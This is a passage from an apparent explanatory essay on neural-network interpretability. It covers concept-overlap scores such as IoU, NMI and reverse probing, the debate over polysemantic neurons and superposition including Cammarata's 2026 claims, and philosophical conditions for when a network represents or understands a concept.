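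ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, such as "French horn". Laina and colleagues add roughly 1,300 more concepts using "expert" classifiers, networks trained on other labelled collections. The experts identify 691 categories of object, 365 kinds of scene, 102 scene attributes, 47 textures and various materials, and detect whether the photograph contains writing. Laina and colleagues argue that the experts' errors are small compared with how loosely concepts and representations match, though they found the classifier for emotional tone somewhat unreliable. Because networks supply these added labels, part of any match with them is agreement between two networks, as with the newer labelling methods for single units.

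The probe is a linear model. It gives each cluster a score, which is a weighted sum of the image's labels, and turns the scores into probabilities q(c | y). Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(c | y) for the clusters that the images actually belong to. Apart from sampling error, no probe can achieve a cross-entropy below the true conditional entropy, so the probe gives a lower bound on the information:

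I(C; Y) = H(C) − H(C | Y) ≥ H(C) − cross-entropy

In the dog-and-cat example, a probe might give dogs an 80% probability of being in the first cluster and cats an 80% probability of being in the second. Its cross-entropy is then 0.72 bits, so it recovers the full 0.28 bits. An overconfident probe that assigns 95% instead of 80% has a cross-entropy of 0.92 bits and recovers only 0.08 bits, so a bad probe makes the match look worse than it is.

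The bound fails if the probe memorises its training images. This is a real risk because the probe has more than two million weights, one for each pairing of 2,300 labels with 1,000 clusters. Laina and colleagues therefore compute the cross-entropy on the 20% of images they kept out of training.

### Red and blue squares and circles

Laina and colleagues use a small example to show what a reverse probe can find that a linear probe misses. The images show red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and the representation gives each combination its own tight cluster in a plane. One possible arrangement has the clusters at the corners of a square:

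| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | red squares | blue circles |
| Bottom | blue squares | red circles |

A vertical line separates squares from circles, so a linear probe for shape is 100% accurate. No straight line separates red from blue, because each colour occupies two opposite corners. Laina and colleagues put the accuracy of the colour probe at 50%, which is chance. (A line that cut off one corner would get 75%, but the standard way of fitting a probe has no reason to prefer one corner to another.)

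The reverse probe avoids this difficulty because the labels "red" and "square" together identify one cluster, as do the labels of every other combination. The mutual information is 2 bits, the maximum for four equal clusters. In the view of Laina and colleagues, the model has discovered "red square" without identifying "red" by itself.

That is a fair description of the clusters, but it is a limited sense of having a concept. A person who understands "red" can apply it to a triangle. This representation doesn't indicate where a red triangle would go, because the red squares and red circles share no direction.

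Linear reverse probes can also underestimate mutual information. If red squares and blue circles shared one cluster, and blue squares and red circles shared another, colour and shape together would determine the cluster exactly. But neither alone would help predict it, and a weighted sum of the two would do no better than chance. The true mutual information would be 1 bit, but the probe would estimate it as zero.

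Clustering also hides concepts that a linear probe would find easily. K-means groups images by their overall distance from one another. If "wheel" affects only a few of the 2,048 activations, a photograph with a wheel may be almost as close to photographs without wheels as to others with them, and the clusters will reflect other differences. So although a high score from reverse probing shows that the labelled concepts account for much of how the representation groups images, a low score doesn't show that the concepts are absent.

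### Why the number of clusters must stay fixed

The information between clusters and labels grows with K, the number of clusters. Splitting a cluster never reduces this information, and if each image has its own cluster, the cluster identifies the image. Laina and colleagues confirmed that their estimates rose steadily as K increased. Comparing one network at K = 500 with another at K = 1,000 would therefore favour the second, regardless of what either had learned.

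Normalising does not solve this. Laina and colleagues also ran their method on Places-365, a collection of scenes, with both values of K. For the model MoCo-v2, the NMI was 0.544 with 500 clusters and 0.548 with 1,000. The probe's accuracy at naming the right cluster fell from 41% to 34%, and the AMI from 0.518 to 0.473. If NMI and AMI use the same average of entropies, they are related by

AMI = (NMI − e) / (1 − e)

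where e is the NMI that a random grouping would get. Solving for e gives about 0.05 with 500 clusters and 0.14 with 1,000. The NMI held steady only because the part due to chance grew as the real match got weaker.

In the main ImageNet results, MoCo-v3, one of the best models, has an NMI of 0.715 and an AMI of 0.645. CMC, one of the weaker ones, has 0.520 and 0.393. By the same calculation, both pairs imply that chance alone would give an NMI of about 0.2, so that is the baseline for reading these scores, rather than zero. When K is fixed, the chance level is nearly the same for every model, so correcting for it hardly affects their order. The order also stayed mostly the same for values of K from 1,000 to 3,000, although as K rose, BYOL moved closer to the top models and PCL-v2 fell further behind. The order is similar to the order by classification accuracy, but not identical.

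An NMI of 0.65 may be limited by the concept vocabulary as much as by the network. Laina and colleagues trained a probe to predict ImageNet's own classes from the expert labels, as if the classes were a network's clusters. It was right 46.8% of the time, with an NMI of 0.642. When they left the ImageNet labels out of the input, the clusters of the model OBoW gave an accuracy of 46.9% and an NMI of 0.648. Human-made categories were no easier to describe with these concepts than categories a network had made without labels.

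### What each group of concepts adds

Laina and colleagues also measured which concepts account for the clusters. They first trained a reverse probe on the ImageNet labels alone, then added one group of expert labels at a time. The table gives the NMI multiplied by 100 and the change from adding each group by itself.

| Model | ImageNet labels alone | Objects | Scenes | Materials | Textures | Other |
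|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1 | 47.70 | +2.73 | +2.92 | +2.93 | +1.04 | +0.21 |
| MoCo-v2 | 57.39 | +2.43 | +2.09 | +2.03 | +0.43 | −0.24 |
| SwAV | 61.94 | +2.42 | +1.92 | +2.01 | +0.23 | −0.20 |
| SeLa-v2 | 63.29 | +2.23 | +1.69 | +1.69 | +0.03 | −0.45 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 64.29 | +2.17 | +1.54 | +1.70 | +0.12 | −0.35 |
| OBoW | 64.73 | +2.77 | +1.82 | +2.13 | +0.11 | −0.15 |
| MoCo-v3 | 67.69 | +1.51 | +0.32 | +0.21 | −0.36 | −0.38 |

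"Textures" includes colours, and "Other" covers writing, emotional tone and photographic style. ImageNet labels account for most of the match in every model, although none of the models saw those labels in training. They account for the least in MoCo-v1, the oldest of the three MoCo models. In a related test, the probe predicted MoCo-v1's clusters about as well from everyday object labels in two other collections as from ImageNet labels. ImageNet has separate labels for many dog breeds and those collections do not, so Laina and colleagues infer that MoCo-v1's clusters miss such fine distinctions.

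For most of the models, scenes and materials add about as much as objects. This doesn't show that all three are equally important, because the ImageNet labels already cover much of what the object experts could add. The negative numbers must come from the limits of training a probe on finite data, since in principle an extra label never makes the clusters less predictable. This suggests that changes of a few tenths mean little, so the texture column shows only one clear effect, in MoCo-v1.

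For MoCo-v3, the gains from adding each group of concepts separately sum to 1.3 points, but adding every group at once raises the NMI by 3.8 points, to 71.45. The larger gain suggests that some concepts help to identify a cluster only in combination with others, and that Laina and colleagues go too far in saying that MoCo-v3 shares very little information with concepts outside ImageNet.

Individual clusters show which distinctions the added labels capture. MoCo-v2 had two clusters of French horns that could not be distinguished by their ImageNet label, and adding the label "person" separated horns with players from horns without. Other pairs of clusters separated flying birds from perched ones, and cut fruit from whole fruit. A person would recognise these distinctions as sensible, but a test against ImageNet labels alone would count them as errors.

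The measured match between concepts and clusters is weaker on unfamiliar photographs. Laina and colleagues applied six of their trained probes to ObjectNet, a collection designed to make object recognition difficult, leaving out the ImageNet labels. Accuracy fell from 40–48% on ImageNet to 12–21% on ObjectNet. They attribute this to the difference between the two collections. The networks may group the new photographs differently, or the expert classifiers may label them badly, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

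### The same measure on single neurons

NMI can also compare one neuron with one concept. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) describes a tool that computes the NMI between every neuron's activations and every concept's labels, and calls this score the neuron's saliency for that concept. Unlike IoU, NMI needs no cut-off for when a neuron counts as active, and it also detects a neuron whose activation falls when the concept is present.

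A neuron can be salient for many concepts at once, so they add a measure of specialisation:

selectivity(i, j) = saliency(i, j) / Σ saliency(i, c)

Here i is the neuron, j is the concept, and the sum runs over every concept c in the test. Suppose a neuron has a saliency of 0.30 for "wheel", 0.20 for "road" and 0.10 for "car". Its selectivity for "wheel" is 0.30/0.60 = 0.5. Without "road" in the test, it would be 0.75. With 300 unrelated concepts added to the original three, each with a saliency of 0.01, it would be 0.08. The neuron is the same in all three cases, so selectivities are comparable only within one set of concepts, as Knauer and colleagues acknowledge.

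The tool checks for chance with a permutation test. It shuffles the labels among the samples many times, keeping each sample's labels together so that related concepts stay related, and recalculates the scores each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a score at least as high as the real one. Because a network has so many pairs of neurons and concepts, some will score highly by chance. The tool therefore compares each real score with the highest score anywhere in each shuffle, and corrects further for testing both saliency and selectivity. This addresses the problem that network dissection has when it picks the best of a thousand concepts. A significant result means that an association is unlikely to be due to chance, but the association may still be weak.

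Knauer and colleagues tried the tool on TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. They had TabPFN use records of emergency-department visits to predict outcomes such as death in hospital or transfer to intensive care. The concepts were diagnostic codes at three levels of detail, for instance "signs and symptoms", "shock" and "cardiogenic shock". TabPFN predicted the outcomes fairly well, scoring 0.79 to 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but fewer than 1% of its neurons were significantly salient and selective for any diagnosis. The most selective matches were with the broadest codes, which is expected because there are only 24 of those and 354 of the narrowest.

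One neuron in the first layer responded to a group of fluid and electrolyte disorders, but much less to dehydration, which belongs to the same input column. Knauer and colleagues read this as a sign that the network separates conditions that its input groups together. Another neuron, near the end of the network, matched circulatory disease in general. Among patients with such a disease, its activity was closely related to the input columns for irregular heartbeat and high blood pressure, which is consistent with the neuron combining related conditions. Both readings are plausible, but a neuron that tracked something correlated with these diagnoses, such as age, could produce a similar score.

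## The case that overlap is evidence of understanding

IoU and NMI both measure how well a network's activity matches human labels. The argument that a good match is evidence of understanding starts from the fact that nobody trained the network to produce it. A network that learns to tell bedrooms from kitchens receives only photographs and the names of places, yet one of its units may end up responding to table lamps. Chance is a poor explanation when many units match, and no programmer wrote a lamp detector. The remaining explanation is that lamps help to distinguish bedrooms from kitchens, so training favoured weights that detect them. On this view, the network learned the concept without being taught it because the concept was useful, which is roughly how people acquire many of their own concepts.

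Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the facts better than its rivals. A single unit that matches lamps could be a fluke, so the argument depends on which concepts appear, in which layers and in which networks.

### Detectors that nobody asked for

The lamp unit is a real example that Bau and colleagues take from an earlier study, in which people inspected a network trained only to name scenes and found that some units behaved as object detectors. Bau and colleagues also show that a network trained without labels to generate video has a unit that detects people.

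Their own comparison used two copies of AlexNet, one trained on places and the other on objects. Detectors for colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth. We would expect this order if networks build complex concepts out of simple ones. The architecture explains part of it, since a unit in AlexNet's first layer covers a patch only 11 pixels wide and could not detect a bed however long it was trained. But the architecture doesn't explain why object detectors appear in later layers. The copy trained on places also had more detectors for high-level concepts, even though only the other copy was trained with object labels. That makes sense if a scene is largely a collection of objects, so that detecting a bed and a lamp is most of what a network needs to classify a bedroom.

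A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that units come to represent the concepts a task requires, but this result only weakly supports that idea. The task is about colour, and the simplest explanation for the missing detectors is that the input contains no colour. The result is more useful as a check on the overlap score, which was low for colour, as it should be with black-and-white input.

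These matches would mean little if any arbitrary mixture of units matched just as many concepts. To find out, Bau and colleagues took the list of activations f(x) from the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of the places network and multiplied it by a random rotation matrix Q:

r = Q f(x)

If there were only two units, one for lamps and one for beds, a 45-degree rotation would produce (lamp + bed)/√2 and (bed − lamp)/√2. The first new unit would respond to both objects. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it. In the experiment, the rotated representation had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original, and partial rotations removed fewer.

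So training had lined concepts up with individual units, which was not inevitable. That supports the argument, but the experiment also limits what the count of detectors can show. The original network and the rotated one give the same answer to every photograph, so if one understands lamps, the other does too, even though the original has five times as many detectors. A low count is therefore not a sign that a network lacks understanding, though a high count may still be a sign that it has some.

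### Chess without human games

Human choices shape even an unlabelled collection of photographs, because people decide what to photograph and usually put it near the middle of the frame. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, avoids this problem because it learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear probes to predict human chess concepts from the network's activations. They took many of the concepts from Stockfish, a chess program that evaluated positions partly by rules people had written, such as rules about king safety. Many of these concepts became easier to predict as AlphaZero trained. In a separate test, they modelled AlphaZero's own evaluation of positions as a weighted sum of the pieces on the board. The weights came to resemble the values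 that chess books give beginners, in which a rook is worth about five pawns and a queen about nine.

This is probably the best evidence for the argument, because human labels and human games cannot have supplied the concepts. People and AlphaZero share only the rules of chess, and an advantage in pieces matters to anyone who wants to win under those rules. The piece values also go beyond overlap. A probe shows that someone can read a concept from the activations, whereas the piece values describe how AlphaZero's judgement of a position varies with the pieces. Even so, this is a correlation across positions, and it doesn't identify the part of the network responsible. (Concepts have also travelled in the other direction: grandmasters have studied puzzles chosen to teach them ideas from AlphaZero, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand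 What AI Learns* (2026).)

Räz (2023) defends such methods on philosophical grounds in *Methods for Identifying Emergent Concepts in Deep Neural Networks*. He argues that network dissection and related techniques provide evidence that networks learn non-trivial relations between concepts. But he cautions that researchers specify a concept by giving examples, and any set of examples fits more than one concept. If every wheel in the test photographs is a dark disc, a match with those photographs can't show whether the unit detects wheels or dark discs. Räz recommends combining several methods and using artificial images, in which a researcher can vary one property at a time.

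### Units that respond to unrelated things

The main obstacle to the argument is that many units do not seem to match any single concept. A well-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in one small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such units polysemantic.

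A concept score can easily overlook a unit's responses to other concepts. Suppose a unit responds equally to ten unrelated objects, each covering 0.5% of all pixels, and is active nowhere else. Network dissection keeps the top 0.5% of the unit's activations, so each object gets a tenth of the active area, or 0.05% of the pixels. The IoU with any one of them is 0.05 / (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.05), or about 0.053. This is above the threshold of 0.04, so the method would count the unit as a detector for one of the ten objects and discard the other nine labels.

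The leading explanation for polysemantic units has been the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It holds that a network can represent more features than it has neurons, as long as most of the features are rarely present. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's snout.

The smallest case has two features and one number in which to store them. Let x₁ be the strength of "wheel" in an image and x₂ the strength of "beak". The network stores

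h = x₁ − x₂

and then recovers x₁ as max(0, h) and x₂ as max(0, −h). An image with a wheel of strength 0.8 and no beak gives h = 0.8, and the network recovers 0.8 and 0, which is correct. An image with only a beak works equally well, with h negative. The method fails when both are present. A wheel of 0.8 and a beak of 0.5 give h = 0.3, so the network recovers a faint wheel and no beak. But if each feature independently appears in 1% of images, both appear together in only one image in 10,000. Storing two features in one number is then worth an occasional error.

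Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress and recover artificial features in this way. With 20 features and five numbers to store them in, a purely linear network kept only the five most important features. A network that set negative outputs to zero did the same when the features were usually present. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them by letting them interfere with one another, at first in opposite pairs like the wheel and the beak. This proves that superposition can happen, but they say it is very unclear how much of it carries over to real networks.

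If real networks do this on a large scale, single units are the wrong place to look for concepts. This is one reason researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are designed to separate the mixed features. However, a polysemantic unit is not proof of superposition. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features can also be separate from one another without lining up with neurons. In the rotated lamp and bed example, the two units have enough room for the two features, but both units are still mixed.

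### Cammarata's rereading of the examples

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped find some of the classic examples, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread them. The essay's main claim is that a network's own neurons are mostly understandable without a second network to untangle them.

Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026) describes Cammarata's argument that the cat-and-car neuron was detecting a V shape common to both. Another example is a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of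 the same kind.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in the original were easy to interpret, but he reports that 99–100% are in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars in general where a larger one had several for particular kinds of car. Superposition predicts instead that a smaller network should pack more unrelated things into each neuron. If this finding holds up in other networks, it is better evidence against superposition than a new reading of old examples, because the two hypotheses predict different results.

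For the messy neurons that remain, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might well call its inputs unrelated.

His best-known figure comes from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. By contrast, in a project he started at OpenAI in 2023, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

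The 1.7% and 90% figures can't be compared directly because they come from different models, tools and criteria, and count different things. A neuron that activates positively for wheels and negatively for beaks counts as one mixed neuron but two clean poles. Even under the same criterion, if 90% of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would be clean at both. The result also depends on how many weak activations the audit includes. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weaker activations involve other voyages and steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the tool had missed because it used only earlier text.

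Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. He warns against relying on a single score for how clean a network is, but says he kept a rough number because early reviewers felt lost without one. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, so his employer has a commercial interest in the claim. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

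Other researchers were less convinced. In Newsroom America's summary of the reactions, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because someone could know the main job of each neuron and still understand very little about how neurons combine to produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that how much these combinations matter is an open question.

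### What the November studies added

Goodfire published more detailed evidence the following month, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of its many subnetworks. When they silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these subnetworks, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time, but the comparison was with random text, and a passage about Colorado is much easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Utah.

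A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This reversed 73% of the reversible damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues conclude that most neurons have either a single role or one that matters far more than the rest, though they accept that some are truly polysemantic.

The model they chose may make neurons look tidier than usual. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in error to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as size increased, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So even if every neuron had a clear label, explaining one predicted token could require reading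 hundreds of thousands of labels. inneratom-ai has promised a test of the 90% figure but has not yet published it.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. The inputs have nothing obvious in common, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John" (the program is John the Ripper). An automatic description of the inputs that activate this neuron did not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

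These results suggest that a neuron can be easy to understand and still have low concept-overlap scores. If the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, it responds to a single clear feature, but neither "cat" nor "car" describes that feature, so the neuron would score poorly against both labels. The "John" neuron would also score poorly if researchers labelled only the topics of the passages.

### Where the argument needs more than overlap

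The claim that nobody taught the network the concept rests on how the network was trained, not on overlap scores. It holds for AlphaZero and, with some allowance for how people take photographs, for the scene network. It is much weaker for language models such as Qwen3-32B, whose training text contains the word "dog" a huge number of times. Training still produced a neuron for dogs without anyone specifying it, but the concept was already in the text.

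Overlap is direct evidence that some part of the network matches the labels, provided that the match is better than the same test would find in a network that had learned nothing. It doesn't show that the part exists because it is useful. A lamp unit might help the scene network recognise bedrooms, or it might be a by-product of learning about bright shapes above tables, with no effect on the network's answer. The unit would have a high IoU for "lamp" in either case, so the score gives no reason to prefer one explanation. The greater number of object detectors in the scene network suggests that such units tend to be useful, but showing that a particular unit matters requires an intervention on that unit.

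Even if the lamp unit were useful to the network, that would not mean the network understood lamps, just as the classifier that recognised cars by their dark discs did not understand cars. Researchers could check whether the unit fails to respond to desk lamps or responds to paper hats. But they would have very little way to test whether the network connects lamps with light, because it outputs only the names of places.

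## The case that a concept must also be used and connected

A unit with a high IoU for lamps might have no effect on the network's output, and even if the network uses the unit, it might not connect lamps with light. Several philosophers argue that part of a network represents lamps only if the information it carries about them is used, and that the network understands lamps only if it also connects them with other things. On this view, a concept score can show at most that one of several conditions for understanding is met.

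Part of the dispute comes from the word "representation". In machine learning, it means a layer's activations, whatever they contain. Philosophers say that something represents wheels only if it stands for wheels, as a cross on a map stands for a church. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) separates these senses and warns that much interpretability research assumes more than anyone has established.

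### A wheel unit that does nothing

Freiesleben avoids the question of what concepts are and asks what they do. A concept sorts things into those it applies to and those it doesn't, and having one makes certain tasks possible. He sets two matching conditions for a part U of a model to represent a learned concept C:

- Coactivation: U is active when the input is an instance of C.
- Functional role: removing or manipulating U takes away or changes the role that C plays in the model's predictions.

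He is writing about scientific models, not minds. In Newton's law of gravitation, the variable m represents mass because a larger m gives a stronger predicted pull.

Suppose a channel in the small classifier fires on every wheel and on nothing else, so that its IoU is as high as the grid allows. If a researcher sets the channel to zero, the classifier still gives the same answer for every photograph. The channel meets the coactivation condition but has no functional role, so by Freiesleben's definition it doesn't represent wheels.

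If another channel holds a second copy of the information, the pair may represent wheels although neither channel does so alone, because Freiesleben allows a "part" to be a combination of parts. The damage from silencing a channel also has to fall specifically on answers for which wheels matter. If the network became worse at everything, including horses, the later layers might simply depend on the channel's usual level of activity.

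### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a pattern of activations in a language model represents a property of the input if it meets three criteria: the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

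The information criterion requires only mutual information, so a probe that succeeds on new inputs is enough to meet it. It is looser than coactivation because the information may be spread over a whole layer or show up as a drop in activity. Concept scores provide evidence for this criterion but not for the other two.

The use criterion excludes information that a model contains but does not use. Harding's ideal test removes the information about one property, in every form that the later layers could plausibly use, and leaves all other information intact. If the model uses that information, its output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model is continuing "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the intervention changes this to 50% each, the model was probably using information about singular and plural. If it changes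 the output to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the model has switched tense but still treats the subject as singular, so the change is no evidence that it was using that information.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes a similar point with a map of Toronto. Someone who soaks up spilled milk with the map is using it, but isn't using what it records about the streets. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but nobody uses the map for that information. Almost everything is correlated with almost everything else, so if carrying information were enough for representation, nearly every part of a network would represent nearly everything.

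The misrepresentation criterion is meant to explain a model's errors. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that its activations represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher would shift the activations towards "noun", change nothing else, and see whether the model now accepts the sentence. If it does, the activations had misrepresented the word. Activations with no information about nouns and verbs could not have misrepresented the word in this way, because they would not represent parts of speech.

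To stand for a concept, a part must be capable of error. Suppose the wheel channel fires at a dinner plate. This may be an error by a wheel detector, or a correct response by a detector of round things. If the channel stood for whatever makes it fire, it could never be wrong, but it would then stand for everything that sets it off, plates included, and not for wheels. To say that the channel is about wheels is to say that it *shouldn't* fire at plates, and that requires a standard of correctness other than the firing itself.

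Information alone doesn't supply such a standard. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give the traditional examples of smoke, which carries information about fire, and thermometers, which carry information about temperature. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state carries the information that a wheel is present only if one really is, so such information can't be false. Mutual information requires only a correlation, but an exception to a correlation just makes it weaker and doesn't count as a mistake.

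According to Harding, an activation is incorrect if it leads later layers to process the input as though it had a property that it lacks, for instance by raising the score for "car" when the photograph shows a plate. Beckmann and Queloz describe the history of training as another possible source of a standard for correctness. If training kept certain weights because responding to wheels reduced errors, then responding to wheels is the channel's function, and the channel fails to perform it when it fires at a plate.

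The idle channel has neither standard. No later layer treats a plate as a wheel because of it, and its response to wheels never reduced an error. It therefore can't be wrong about wheels, so by Harding's criteria it doesn't represent them, however high its IoU. The score can't be used to detect this, because a plate counts as a mismatch whether the channel mistook it for a wheel or correctly detected a round thing. Even for a channel that the network uses, the standard may be vague. If every disc in the training photographs was a wheel, the channel's history can't settle whether it represents wheels or discs. Harding accepts that when two properties always occur together, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

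For a state to represent something, Yetman requires that it carry information about that thing, that the system be able to exploit the information, that doing so make robust behaviour possible (behaviour that small changes in circumstances don't upset), and that the state help cause that behaviour. He doesn't require that the state be capable of error. He argues that accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. A map that shows only the highways correctly is good enough for a driver who stays on them, and an accurate map held the wrong way round leads reliably to the wrong place. Both points are true, but they don't show that something could represent streets without being able to get them wrong, since the highway map itself gets most of the streets wrong.

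Yetman's other disagreement with Harding matters more for concept scores. Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, whereas Yetman expects a representation to help explain behaviour across many tasks. A map of Toronto should help someone get from any point in the city to any other. Likewise, a channel that represents wheels should help the network tell bicycles from horses as well as cars from boats.

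### Proxies for concepts

According to Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, a part could meet all of these conditions and still not be a concept. He suggests that networks develop stand-ins for concepts, called functional concept proxies. A proxy plays the same causal roles as a concept in every task in a given set, but fails to do so in at least one task outside that set. When the small classifier sorts photographs, its wheel channel makes "car" more likely, as a person's concept of a wheel would. But the channel would not help answer whether the thing in the photograph would roll downhill.

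Boge starts from a modest account of concepts, since a demanding one would exclude networks from the outset. The account draws on work by Newen and Bartels about Alex, a parrot that answered questions about the colours and shapes of objects it had never seen before. On their account, an animal has the concept of a colour only if it also has concepts of a contrasting colour and at least two contrasting properties of another kind, such as two shapes, that it can combine with the colours. They call this set of concepts a minimal semantic net. A unit's IoU for "red" would be the same with or without such a net. The imaginary representation of red and blue squares and circles had a perfect NMI, but it would probably fail this test because it had no separate "red".

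Concepts also gain connections as people learn. Students starting a course on epigenetics, for example, may know only that the word sounds like "genetics". Boge doubts that networks' concepts can grow this way, because their architecture limits the possible connections and they are trained for a single objective. He concedes that brains also have a limited number of connections, so his argument rests mainly on the objective. This argument applies better to a four-class classifier than to a language model, whose single objective of predicting the next word covers a huge variety of tasks.

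Boge also argues from connections that shouldn't be there. Bau and colleagues studied an image generator in which some units produced smudges and other visual flaws. Boge writes that no person would connect beds with greyish-violet smudges, and that if the smudges are as meaningful to the network as the beds, perhaps nothing is meaningful to it. This is less convincing than his argument from missing connections. Someone who believes that whales are fish still has the concept of a whale, despite the false connection. It would be harder to say that someone had the concept of a wheel if they connected wheels with nothing at all.

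Boge's category of proxies is very broad. He accepts that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person". The door has one only because its designers put it there, whereas networks develop their own. He also says that a proxy need not be inferior to a concept, and that systems combining several kinds of input might one day deserve to be credited with real concepts. Such systems are now common, and his verdict on older image networks doesn't settle whether these systems have concepts.

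### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz are more willing to attribute understanding to language models. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and distinguish three tiers of understanding by what the model connects and the mechanism it uses to do so.

| Tier | What the model connects | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing, such as descriptions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge | A feature, meaning a direction in the space of activations |
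| State of the world | Things that are related as a matter of fact, such as the bridge and San Francisco | Learned weights that link features, or an internal record of a changing situation, such as the board in a game of Othello |
| Principled | Many separate facts, through the rule behind them | A circuit, meaning a group of parts that together carry out a general procedure |

Their main example of a circuit comes from a small network that learned to add numbers "modulo 113", which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. The sum of 55 and 71 is 126, which goes past 113 and ends at 13. The network could have memorised a table of answers, and at first it did. Later in training it came to treat each number a as an angle, θ_a = 2πka/113, and to add angles with a rule from trigonometry:

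cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b

A full turn brings the angle back to its starting point, so the sum wraps around automatically. Each possible answer c then gets the score cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c), which is 1 for the right answer. When k = 1, the neighbouring answers 12 and 14 score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to distinguish them reliably from the right answer. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles with different values of k, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

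Concept scores belong to the conceptual tier but cover only part of it. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge should respond to the bridge however it is presented, and should activate most strongly only when the bridge is present. IoU reflects both requirements. Beckmann and Queloz argue that meeting them is not enough, because any model that compresses its data efficiently will contain variables that correlate with whatever produced the data. The feature must also help cause what the model writes about the bridge. Researchers found this effect when they amplified such a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet.

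The scores can count against a model with factual understanding. Suppose a text that mentions only the bridge activates the model's feature for San Francisco. The model has linked the bridge to its location, which is the kind of connection that the state-of-the-world tier requires. But if the labels mark only the passages that mention San Francisco, this activation counts as a false alarm. A score also would not distinguish a network that has learned a rule from one that has memorised a table, because a probe could read the answer 13 from either network when the sum was in its training data.

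Beckmann and Queloz place connections of meaning, such as those between "cat", "mammal" and "furry", in the conceptual tier. Boge finds such connections lacking in image networks, so they disagree partly because they look at different systems. Beckmann and Queloz also warn that a language model runs many mechanisms at once, from memorised text to general circuits, and that the better ones don't always determine the output. A model may contain a circuit that handles logical form correctly and still be less likely to accept a valid argument if one of its premises is that all vegetations are institutions. So even a part that meets every condition may not determine a particular answer.

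### Whether people would pass

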